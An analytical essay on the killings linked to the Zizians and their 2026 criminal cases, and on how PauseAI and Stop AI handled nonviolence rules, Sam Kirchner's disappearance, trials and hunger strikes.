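On New Year's Eve, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Their only child, Michelle Zajko, had become estranged from them that year and joined LaSota's circle. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) reports that in 2023 police arrested LaSota for allegedly obstructing the investigation. She left jail several months later, after a court lowered her bail, and never attended her court dates.

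Lind survived and agreed to testify against Dao and Leatham. Someone killed him on 17 January 2025, when he was 82. Three days later, David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, died in a shootout after stopping a car in Vermont. Another agent killed one of the car's occupants, Felix Bauckholt, and wounded the driver, Teresa Youngblut. In February, a landowner in rural Maryland found LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank living in box trucks on his property, and police arrested them.

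Two of the six people who died, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were Zizians shot by people outside the group. The other four were a landlord, a border agent and a member's parents. The usual phrase, "six deaths linked to the Zizians", can therefore mislead readers into thinking the group murdered six people.

### The criminal cases in late 2026

The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven people were in jail in three states in February 2026, all awaiting trial. Each person's latest known legal status is listed below.

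| Defendant | Main charges | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind; murder of Borhanian | Awaiting trial in February 2026 after repeated delays |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | First-degree murder of her parents, and conspiracy; gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland; a federal charge of lying to a Vermont gun dealer | Denies killing her parents; was still in custody in Maryland when Pennsylvania brought the murder charges in June 2026 |
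| Teresa Youngblut | Federal murder charge over Maland's death | Pleaded not guilty; faces a possible death sentence; no trial yet |
| Ziz LaSota | Federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive | Pleaded not guilty; in custody and representing herself |
| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Case suspended; free |

Dao and Leatham are charged with murder for the death of their own companion. Lind fired the shot, but prosecutors argue that the two were responsible for her death, according to Courthouse News. The prosecution's case depended heavily on Lind. Prosecutors allege that Snyder killed him to stop him testifying, according to the reporter Sarah Hopkins. MCAC's *Courtroom tensions flare as ‘Zizian’ cult murder case nears trial*, an article on the website of a Maryland security agency, reports that the prosecution's main remaining witness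 was 80 and losing his memory.

Prosecutors charged Zajko with murder three and a half years after her parents died. Tanner Rouse, the district attorney, admitted in WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* that there was no "smoking gun". His case rests on many smaller pieces of evidence, such as shell casings that allegedly match others from her garden in Vermont, and a recording in which someone arriving at the house seems to say "Mom". Investigators also say she wrote a list of mistakes made during the killings. Rouse says Zajko did not act alone, but he does not know who was with her. Law&Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that the authorities are not sure who fired. CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania* reports that Zajko said she had been falsely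 accused, in a 20-page handwritten letter that her lawyer released in April 2025.

Nobody has charged LaSota with a killing. She could receive up to 15 years if a jury convicts her of the federal gun offence, and she says other prisoners have assaulted and blackmailed her (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). The judge warned her that dismissing her lawyer would probably be a big mistake, but she insisted and will represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

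Some recent details come from Andy Ngo, a writer openly hostile to the group. *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* reports that Maryland suspended its case against LaSota in August 2026, and that her former lawyer expected a sentence of only 15 to 21 months in the federal case. *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release* quotes a handwritten order of 24 November in which the judge refused to release her before trial, calling her "a flight risk and a danger". The order does not decide whether she is guilty.

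### The dispute over the Vermont shooting

According to the official account, a hotel employee reported Youngblut and Bauckholt because they were wearing black tactical clothing and Youngblut seemed to be carrying a gun. Officers watched the pair for several days. Border agents then stopped their car for an immigration check because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt, a German citizen, as having an expired visa. Prosecutors say Youngblut got out and opened fire without warning, and that Bauckholt tried to draw a gun.

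In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, challenged this account of the minutes before the shooting. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* reports his argument that the agents already knew the visa was valid. He wrote that more than half an hour after stopping the car, they decided to remove the pair by force and hold them on suspicion of "alien smuggling", and that the shooting started only after that decision. Barth also noted that the officers had reasons to protect themselves, and that investigators interviewed them late and with their lawyers present.

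Barth's description leaves open who fired first. His motion asked the judge to order the government to preserve its evidence, some of which may be on officers' personal phones. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) adds that the defence had received only limited information after waiting 18 months. Judge Christina Reiss shared some of the defence's frustration. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports that at a hearing on 28 September, the first in over a year, Reiss said she would now supervise the exchange of evidence. She set another hearing for 23 November.

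If Barth is right, Youngblut and Bauckholt were facing a forcible arrest on a doubtful suspicion. That would make the shooting look less like a planned attack and more like a confrontation that turned deadly, though it wouldn't by itself justify killing an agent.

### The belief in never giving way

Confrontation was especially important in the group's thinking. Decision theory is the study of how a rational person should choose, and some rationalists favour versions of it in which a person considers how others will respond to the kind of person they are. In a standard example, a blackmailer who can predict that someone will never pay has no reason to threaten them. It may therefore be wise to be a person who never pays, even though paying might look cheaper once a threat arrives.

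In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 investigation in Asterisk magazine, Brennan reports that the Zizians took a much more extreme lesson from an obscure version of the theory. They concluded that a person should always escalate when threatened.

Other rationalists regard this as a misreading. Refusing to pay a blackmailer is very different from attacking one, and the argument works only if the person making the threat can predict the response and would be deterred by it. A border agent who stops a car knows nothing about the driver's decision theory, so it can't deter the agent. If a tenant fights off a landlord, the courts will send the police, whose job includes dealing with people who resist.

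Even where deterrence is possible, it has to prevent almost every threat to be worthwhile. Suppose that giving way to a threat does a person 1 unit of harm, while a violent fight does 100 because it ends in prison or death. Someone known for giving way might face ten threats in their life, for a total of 10 units. Someone known for fighting would be better off only if they faced fewer than 0.1 threats on average, so their reputation would have to prevent more than 99% of the threats. Preventing 90% would be remarkable, but it would still leave one fight and 100 units of harm.

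### What the Asterisk investigation found

Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with various groups on the edges of the rationalist community, and others who remembered its early years. The interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. People may have spoken more openly to an insider, but ten acquaintances are not a representative sample. The evidence about the Zizians is especially limited because the group has no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any account of its inner workings speculative.

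Two other groups, Leverage Research and Black Lotus, left some members traumatised, but neither has been linked to a killing. Leverage Research was an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Some of its staff came to believe that mental processes could pass between people, and began to treat "demons" as more than a metaphor. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist.

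Dill's method of handling complaints shows how a small group can mislead its members. When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill would consult several others. If even one took his side, he sent that person to speak to the objector, who never heard from those who thought Dill was wrong. If each follower has a one in four chance of agreeing with him and he asks four of them, there is a 68% chance that at least one will agree.

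Isolation at Leverage was less planned. Living together saved money, and the organisation provided meals, transport, help with mental health crises and handling of people's post. Many researchers therefore depended on one organisation for their income, home, friends and therapy. After leaving, some found it hard to manage on their own.

People who came out of such groups unharmed often had somewhere else to go. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knew members of many dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that two people could have very different experiences of the same organisation, depending on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. Savings, a job elsewhere or a friend with a spare room can provide that security. Friends who don't know the rest of the group can also tell a member that an idea is absurd.

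Practical work seems to have helped as well. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early shared house for rationalists. He thought the future of the universe depended on whether he got out of bed and learned to program. But the people around him helped him learn, and he became a programmer who donates to AI safety. Residents of Benton House remembered learning to drive and finding jobs, while members of the damaging groups remembered ten-hour conversations about each other's motives. It is easier to check whether a program runs than whether someone has hidden selfish motives.

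This comparison fits what people told Brennan about leaving. A member with no money and no other home risks losing everything by objecting. But the comparison doesn't prove that work and outside friends prevented harm, since healthier people may find it easier to keep both.

### Testing the explanations

One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are not unusually dysfunctional and that their troubles just attract more interest. A rough calculation gives this some support. Suppose, for illustration, that the wider community had 10,000 members for four years. At the average American homicide rate of roughly 6 per 100,000 people a year, its members would be expected to commit about 2.4 killings. If the allegations are true, people linked to the Zizians killed four outsiders, which is not far above the expected number. But a community of mostly educated professionals should be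 less violent than average. At a quarter of the national rate, the expected number would be 0.6, and four would be striking. All four killings are also attributed to one small group, so the total is weak evidence about other rationalists.

Recruitment is part of the explanation. Brennan argues that LessWrong's founding essays seem to promise readers an art of thinking that will solve their problems and let them help save humanity. People with severe problems find this promise especially attractive. Most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position because of mental illness, past abuse or lack of money. Transgender people were particularly likely to join these groups, partly because many had lost their families' support and had trouble finding friends who accepted them.

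Some of this fits the Zizians. LaSota is transgender, several members lived in trucks, and Zajko had broken with her parents. But Bauckholt had worked as a trader in New York, and news reports describe the group as highly intelligent computer scientists, who could probably have found well-paid work. Leverage and Black Lotus also drew in vulnerable people, and neither group is known to have killed anyone. Distress may explain why some people stayed with LaSota, but it can't explain why her group in particular turned violent.

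Fear of extinction from AI makes a person's choices seem enormously important. One interviewee familiar with the Zizians thought this gave them a story in which they mattered and could justify doing strange things. He also thought it distorted their sense of scale, so that a gunfight with police could seem no more unusual than an argument about washing up. Several other interviewees blamed consequentialism.

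The victims, though, had nothing to do with AI. Killing a landlord or an elderly couple in Pennsylvania would not delay a dangerous AI system, and nobody has shown that the attackers thought it would. A more specific belief, the duty to escalate when threatened, fits the attack on Lind and the Vermont shooting better. Brennan considers it the real cause, since the Zizians had argued for it seriously for years before the violence. It fits the deaths of Zajko's parents less well, because her mother had apologised for their quarrel by text message a few hours earlier.

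Prosecutors describe motives that are common in murder trials, including an eviction, a family quarrel and a witness who was about to testify. A strange theory may not have created these disputes, but it may have removed the usual reasons for settling them peacefully. The known facts are consistent with this explanation, but the trials may show that ordinary anger or fear of prison was enough to explain the killings.

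Authorities describe LaSota as the group's apparent leader, and she supplied many of its ideas. Several people told Brennan that the clearest sign that someone was becoming a Zizian was that they disappeared from the internet for a few months. Members thought one half of the brain could sleep while the other stayed awake. Brennan suspects their experiments with this left them less able to reason.

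But a dominant leader doesn't explain everything. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have controlled his sleep or his friendships. If the charge against him is true, her writing could influence someone who was largely outside the group. The defendants in Maryland have also insisted that they are not LaSota's victims. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) reports that LaSota denied that she needed protection from her co-defendants, and that Zajko and Blank immediately agreed. Loyal followers might say this, but so might people who had made their own decisions.

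Other influences came from outside the rationalist community. The group combined its views about AI with radical veganism, anarchism and a belief that society was persecuting transgender people. In court, its members have talked far more about persecution than about AI. Leatham called one hearing "a show trial to coordinate the genocide of transgender people", and Zajko has accused the government of framing Youngblut. People in jail may emphasise what seems most relevant to their treatment, so these statements are weak evidence about their earlier motives. Hardly any vegans or transgender people commit murder, so neither identity explains the violence. Rejection by relatives and strangers may have made a closed group more attractive, while high rents made it harder to live anywhere else.

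The best explanation is probably that isolation made an extreme idea easier to believe, and the idea then made ordinary conflicts more dangerous. The weakest part of this explanation is the causal link between the blog and each killing, which prosecutors have not yet established.

### What the community did, and whether exclusion helped

The 2019 protest was a public warning to the community, three years before anyone died. The protesters had blocked people from entering an event, so keeping them away from later ones was reasonable.

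Later warnings were more explicit. An anonymous website, which popularised the name "Zizians", described LaSota's theories and advised people to avoid her. In February 2023 a LessWrong post passed on a separate community alert about her. By then three of the six people were dead. These warnings may have protected some readers, but nobody can count the people who decided not to join. They could not have helped Lind, who already knew how dangerous some of the group's members could be.

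There is no known attack on a rationalist event after the exclusions, and all of the later victims were elsewhere. The evidence supports only the conclusion that exclusion protected the events, without making the excluded people less dangerous to anyone else. Exclusion may also have shifted harm from the community to other people, but Lind might have met the group anyway, because it would have needed somewhere to live even if it had still been welcome at workshops.

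Exclusion may also have made LaSota's friends harder to observe. People at Leverage stopped going to rationalist parties because they were uncomfortable having to keep defending their employer, and they lost touch with critics as a result. If something similar happened to LaSota's friends, exclusion cut them off from people who might have argued with them or noticed that they were getting worse. A group that expels its most extreme members also risks creating a rival, as later happened to PauseAI.

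Brennan recommends staying in contact with friends in a troubled group and having normal conversations with them, without attacking the group or making them defend it. Event organisers can still ban someone from a conference, since a ban doesn't require all of that person's friends to abandon them. If a person has made threats, nobody should have to risk their own safety to remain that person's link to ordinary life. A friend who learns of a planned attack should tell the police.

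Even the authorities, who have far more power than any conference host, did not prevent the later deaths. Police and courts knew about the 2022 attack on Lind, and Pennsylvania held LaSota for months in 2023. She then missed her court dates and stayed free until 2025. Nobody has charged her with a killing, so keeping her in jail might not have saved anyone, but her case shows how easily a known suspect can disappear by moving between states.

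### Screening workshops and supporting newcomers

One proposal after the killings was to screen people before they attend intensive workshops. Organisers could ask about threats or violence at earlier events, consult references and check whether an applicant is in a mental health crisis. Screening for past conduct would have kept the 2019 protesters out of later workshops, though organisers had already excluded them without a formal system. Screening would not have affected Snyder if he did learn the ideas from a blog.

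Screening for distress is harder to defend. Violence is so rare that almost everyone it excluded would be harmless, and some would be people like Blume who would have benefited. One of Brennan's interviewees thought the early rationalists had helped struggling newcomers but stopped once they became successful. The interviewee also thought newcomers without support are easily exploited by anyone who offers to help. Brennan is not sure this is right, because the community still supports many such people. If it is right, strict screening could send vulnerable applicants towards the groups that organisers fear.

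A workshop can also reduce the danger by keeping sessions short and leaving participants enough time to sleep. This would protect everyone, including people whose difficulties an application form wouldn't reveal. The Center for Applied Rationality mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help. Leverage's debugging sessions, which were attempts to find and fix faults in someone's thinking, went on for many hours.

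Another proposal is to recruit more stable people, such as those with established careers, families and friends outside the community. They can leave a bad group more easily and give practical help to less secure members. But they are most useful if they spend time with those members. If they socialise only among themselves, the community will be more stable on average, but its most vulnerable members will still be grouped together without that help.

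Brennan also thinks the community should tell newcomers that most of them will never get a job in AI safety, without implying that their lives are pointless if they do something else. Someone who thinks that only this work matters may accept any project that offers a way in, however badly its leader treats them. Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have several groups of friends, and to distrust long chains of abstract reasoning, especially those that conclude that hurting someone is acceptable.

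These measures take little effort and would be worth taking even if they never prevented a killing, because they also protect people from exploitation and abuse, which are much more common. To prevent violence, Brennan suggests reviving Yudkowsky's "ethical injunctions" against acts such as murder. LaSota's circle knew Yudkowsky's work well, so publishing such a rule was not enough. Newcomers are more likely to follow a rule if they hear it from friends and still have friends outside the group who would be horrified if they broke it.

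## PauseAI's rules of conduct and the breakaway group Stop AI

Campaign groups have an advantage over a loose network like the rationalist community because they can ask people to accept written rules before a protest and send home anyone who breaks them. PauseAI has such rules, and so does PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Holly Elmore leads. In 2024 two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, left PauseAI US because it banned lawbreaking, and founded a more confrontational group, Stop AI. In November 2025 Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague, and OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors.

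### What the rules forbid, and why

PauseAI US described its rules in a public statement shortly after the alert at OpenAI. Volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Someone who has decided to hurt people can lie and sign anyway, but the agreement gives organisers a clear reason to remove anyone who breaks it, and newcomers learn from the start that nobody in the group will admire them for violence.

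Organisers vet the signs people bring and reject some because their words or pictures, such as images of blood, might suggest violence. They also ban exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take as a threat. An office worker walking past can't tell whether a stranger's violent slogan is a joke, and an unstable person in the crowd might take it as encouragement. The rule still allows severe criticism. PauseAI US tells AI companies that they are putting the whole world at risk, but describes this as "a moral message, never a threat".

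Before a protest, organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site. Police who know what to expect are less likely to overreact, and guards know whom to approach if someone in the crowd behaves strangely. During the protest, one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement, because a blocked pavement gives the police a reason to break up a lawful protest and can lead to pushing between protesters and passers-by.

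PauseAI's international organisation has a *Protesters Code of Conduct*, under which participants promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression and to report threatening behaviour to organisers or the police. They also promise "action over doom", which means concentrating on practical solutions. This may help people who would otherwise despair. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* bans threats in all the group's spaces, including online ones, and sets penalties ranging from an informal talk to a permanent ban and a report to the authorities.

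PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* makes one designated person responsible for concerns about anyone's safety. Members should call the emergency services first if someone is in danger, write down what they saw or heard, and leave any investigation to the designated person. That person can suspend someone while assessing a report, without deciding that they are at fault. A suspension of this kind is useful when the evidence is alarming but unclear.

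The protocol has two weaknesses. It lists distress and sudden changes in behaviour mainly as warning signs that someone is a victim, although a person who is becoming dangerous may show them too. It also says that complaints about senior leaders should go to an outside adviser, but PauseAI gives the adviser's name only as "to be confirmed". Kirchner was a founder of his group, so his colleagues would have needed such an adviser.

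### A dispute over the meaning of nonviolence

In 2026 the international organisation publicly cut ties with PauseAI US. Its announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, argued that attacking people's character was incompatible with a commitment to nonviolence. LessWrong readers disagreed about this. One called it absurd to treat such criticism as a kind of violence, because people have to judge each other's character to cooperate. Another pointed out that Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg trial" of all AI company employees, including safety researchers, and considered this an indirect call for violence by the state. Someone else replied that a criminal trial is a lawful way to deal with people who endanger others.

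The need for funding may have made PauseAI more cautious. One commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major AI safety funder, had refused to support PauseAI under a ban on "calls for violence" so broad that it covered jokes by fictional characters.

PauseAI may have had good reasons to separate from Elmore's group, but it should not have relied on its rule against violence. Volunteers need to know that a threat is an emergency and an insult is not. The protest code's separate promise to treat people with respect would have covered the complaint.

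### How two activists left to found Stop AI

Kirchner, an electrical engineer, originally organised protests under the name "No AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. On 12 February 2024, he and PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. PauseAI US did most of the organising and ran the protest under its own rules.

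Reichstadter had much more protest experience. Morgan (2026) recounts that in 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike in Miami over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He met Kirchner through PauseAI and came to San Francisco in 2024.

Both men wanted to protest through civil disobedience, which means breaking a law openly and without violence, and accepting the penalty. PauseAI US says its leaders would not let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors or obstruct people trying to leave. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Fortune. In Morgan's milder account, the two men bonded over tactics that PauseAI did not allow, which led to a new group. Neither Elmore nor Morgan describes fearing at the time that either man would become violent.

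### Stop AI's case for breaking the law

Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AGI and on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. In February 2025, one protester told the local television station KTVU that nobody could prove a system smarter than people would stay safe forever, and that without such proof companies should never build one (*'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*).

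Stop AI argues on its website that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly when enough people cooperate, and that nonviolent resistance is "the only answer". Its members think that blockades attract attention that lawful protests do not. They blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. In November 2025, an investigator walked on stage during a public interview with Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena to testify at their trial. Stop AI wanted the trial, which it said would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered the danger of extinction.

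KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes the group's moral and legal argument that people whose lives are in imminent danger have a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent direct action. On this view, blocking a door is like breaking a window to rescue someone from a fire.

The necessity argument gives protesters no reason to stop at blocking doors. Most people think they may use force against someone who is about to kill their family. Similarly, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion about PauseAI US wrote that the natural response to people who are going to kill you "really has no upper bound". Stop AI therefore needs a separate reason for nonviolence, such as a belief that violence is wrong in itself or would ruin the cause. A member who relied only on necessity might abandon nonviolence once blockades seemed to have failed.

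### The events of November 2025

Morgan reports that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August after internal disputes, though the group later said it had removed him. Members then elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Hall wanted to talk less about extinction because, he said, people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently thought the group was abandoning its radical message, and stormed out of a planning meeting in November.

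Most of the account of what followed comes from Stop AI's statement. The group said that Kirchner assaulted another member that week for refusing to give him access to its money. Fortune identifies this member as Hall. Stop AI also said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Fortune reports only that he had suggested abandoning nonviolence. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says Kirchner told a friend at their last meeting that it was too late for nonviolence. No court has ruled on these allegations, and Kirchner has not answered them in public.

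Members met Kirchner later on the day of the alleged assault. According to Stop AI, he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. The group kept him from getting the money, expelled him and told the police that AI developers might be in danger. Members were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November.

On Friday morning they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. He had written on social media that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Shortly before 11 am, the police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices, according to WIRED. A recording of police radio includes the man's name and an allegation that he might have bought weapons to use at OpenAI's sites. Fortune reports that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI sites.

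OpenAI told employees to stay inside and sent them photographs of him. It told anyone leaving to remove their badge and avoid wearing the company's logo. A senior member of its security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat. Stop AI said it had also contacted security staff at the main American companies trying to build superintelligence.

The police heard about threats to kill and possible weapons, but Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that Kirchner had a weapon or any way to get one. Kirchner also missed a court hearing that Friday over the blockades, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*.

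Kirchner appears to still be missing. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him by June 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, and Omni reported in July that nobody knew where he was. Nobody has publicly reported since then that he was found, and he is not known to have attacked anyone at an AI company.

### How well Stop AI responded

Stop AI got several important things right. Its members took an assault and talk of abandoning nonviolence seriously, even though a founder was responsible for both. They told the police and later the public, though many groups would avoid this for fear of embarrassment. An ordinary financial control also helped, because Kirchner could not take the money without someone else's agreement. If he wanted it for a weapon, as the victim feared, refusing him may have mattered more than any pledge.

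It is harder to judge how fast the group acted, because Stop AI did not say on which day it first called the police or expelled him. Everything from the alleged assault to the public warning happened within a week. The group acted quickly if it called the police that first day, but if it waited until Friday, the companies lost several days in which they could have prepared.

Stop AI's worst mistake was to trust its own judgment of Kirchner. After members met him and he accepted responsibility, they concluded that he was not an immediate threat. That may have been correct, since nobody knows whether he intended to attack anyone. But he disappeared within hours of their last contact, so they clearly didn't understand his state of mind well enough to rely on that conclusion. An apology is weak evidence that a crisis is over, and Kirchner had just lost his place in the group he founded. Agreeing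 to a public confession could have made him more desperate.

The group also did not need to decide whether an attack was likely. If, for example, someone in Kirchner's position had a 2% chance of attempting one in the following week, his friends would be right to think he probably wouldn't, but that risk would still be a good reason to telephone the companies. While one member did that, another could have stayed in touch with Kirchner and looked for professional help.

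An earlier sign of distress appeared in a 2024 Stop AI press release, which quoted Kirchner as saying he would find life "not worth living" if AI replaced people in scientific discovery and took over their jobs. This was a good reason for friends to ask how he was, but a poor one for excluding him, because many people who are frightened of AI might say something similar.

At the end of its statement, Stop AI told Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. It then added: "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." Readers on the effective altruism forum objected to the slogan because hundreds of people had spent that day worrying that Kirchner might attack them. One also insisted that Kirchner's work on AI had to end permanently.

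The criticism of the slogan is fair, but there was good reason to tell Kirchner he could still turn back, because someone who thinks his life is ruined has less to lose. Wynd Kaufmyn, another of the group's organisers, went further in June 2026 when she used a livestream to ask him to get in touch so they could "fight this together". A group can try to bring a missing man to safety without inviting him back into the campaign.

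### Wynd Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, made that appeal on the day her trial opened. She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She, Kirchner and Reichstadter had all faced charges over the blockades, and police had jailed Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

The case concerned a protest on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

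Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty and argued necessity. In California, this defence generally requires an emergency, a greater harm the defendant was trying to prevent, and no adequate lawful alternative. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that he argued for rigorous safety guarantees as AI becomes more capable. It also reports that he later said Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished".

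Russell's testimony could help show that the danger was real and that Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable. It was less useful for showing that chaining one door on a Saturday would reduce the danger, or that she had no lawful alternative, because the police had just offered her one. The jury rejected the defence and convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

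Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said the judge then dismissed, on free speech grounds, the charge of interfering with a business, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The District Attorney's announcement, published before the sentencing, lists all four convictions. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and either pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service. She went to jail on 14 August.

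Kaufmyn had already spent short periods in jail during decades of protest over nuclear weapons and foreign wars, apparently without turning to violence. Her history is a counterexample to some people's fear that breaking minor laws makes it easier to break serious ones later. She acted openly and was willing to go to jail. Her not-guilty plea is somewhat at odds with accepting the penalty, but a defendant can argue that an act was justified and still accept the verdict.

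District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety to achieve their aims. Her complaint has some force because a locked chain may trap someone inside during a fire, even if nobody intends harm, whereas people sitting in a doorway can move. Stop AI could have removed this danger and kept most of the protest's effect by not using the chain.

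Kaufmyn's jailing drew far more attention than her trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the group's press conference on the first day of the trial, but news organisations in several countries covered her jailing. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who had urged nonviolent direct action, suggested that she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. Kaufmyn played down the comparison because her sentence was so short. She and her colleagues had already begun protesting at City Hall, reasoning that politicians were the people who could stop the companies.

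### Blockades and hunger strikes in 2026

Other groups were breaking the law too. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August after a two-hour occupation.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, lawful and unlawful protests took place at the same address. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes a first rally at which former employees of AI companies called for more regulation. At noon, Stop AI members arrived and sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and gave them citations. Stop AI had said in April that it removed Reichstadter in 2025, but he addressed the crowd through a megaphone as one of its co-founders, which suggests that expulsion from such a loose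 group may not last.

Four days later Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. He wants Anthropic to stop "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and to stop developing AI altogether. Davis reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening Outside of Anthropic’s* that Callender also demands that the company spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty and put a warning on its products that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic is very unlikely to agree to all this, so the strike's realistic aim is publicity.

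Callender was following an example from September 2025. Reichstadter had fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days, and said he stopped because his body was beginning to shut down. At the same time, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reports that Trazzi had a narrower demand, which was for DeepMind's chief executive to say that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if its competitors did the same. Neither company responded to the strikers.

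A hunger strike breaks no law and injures nobody else, so PauseAI's promises about violence and lawfulness would not prevent one, but it can kill the striker. Callender has said he will stop if his health falls below limits he has set, or if he finds a better use for his time. Setting these conditions in advance was sensible, but he has to apply them himself while hunger may be affecting his judgement. He also told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that a long strike would be bad publicity for Anthropic, which gives him a reason to go on. A doctor or a trusted friend who could tell him to stop would make the limits more reliable.

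Supporters can make a hunger strike safer or more dangerous. A second person joined Callender on the second day, and several others sat with him around a table of empty plates at Thanksgiving. They may notice if he becomes ill, but their admiration could make it harder for him to end the strike, and some of them may be less careful than he is.

Trazzi's later work is more encouraging. In March 2026 he helped organise a march on the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports that nearly 200 people took part, including PauseAI members and Reichstadter. So a person who has taken drastic action can later organise a much more conventional protest, and lawful campaigners can still march with people who have left their groups.

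### Does a ban on lawbreaking make people safer?

Both groups say they reduce the risk of violence by giving frightened people something useful to do. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that peaceful movements make everyone safer by offering democratic ways to achieve their aims. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Fortune that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The two groups disagree about whether lawful protest is enough for the most determined people.

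The ban clearly protected PauseAI US. When OpenAI told its staff to stay indoors, the group could truthfully say that it had not worked with Stop AI since Kirchner founded it. A ban on all lawbreaking is also easy to apply. Organisers can see whether someone is blocking a door, whereas people may argue at length about whether a padlock and chain count as nonviolent. Lawbreaking can also hamper a small group, since trials take up its time and court orders can keep its best-known members away from the places where they want to protest.

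None of this protected OpenAI's employees. Exclusion made Kirchner harder to observe, as may have happened with the Zizians. His new group also had fewer people who might have restrained him, because it had attracted those who found PauseAI too cautious. Two or three people who want to go further can change the direction of a small group more easily than that of an organisation with hundreds of members.

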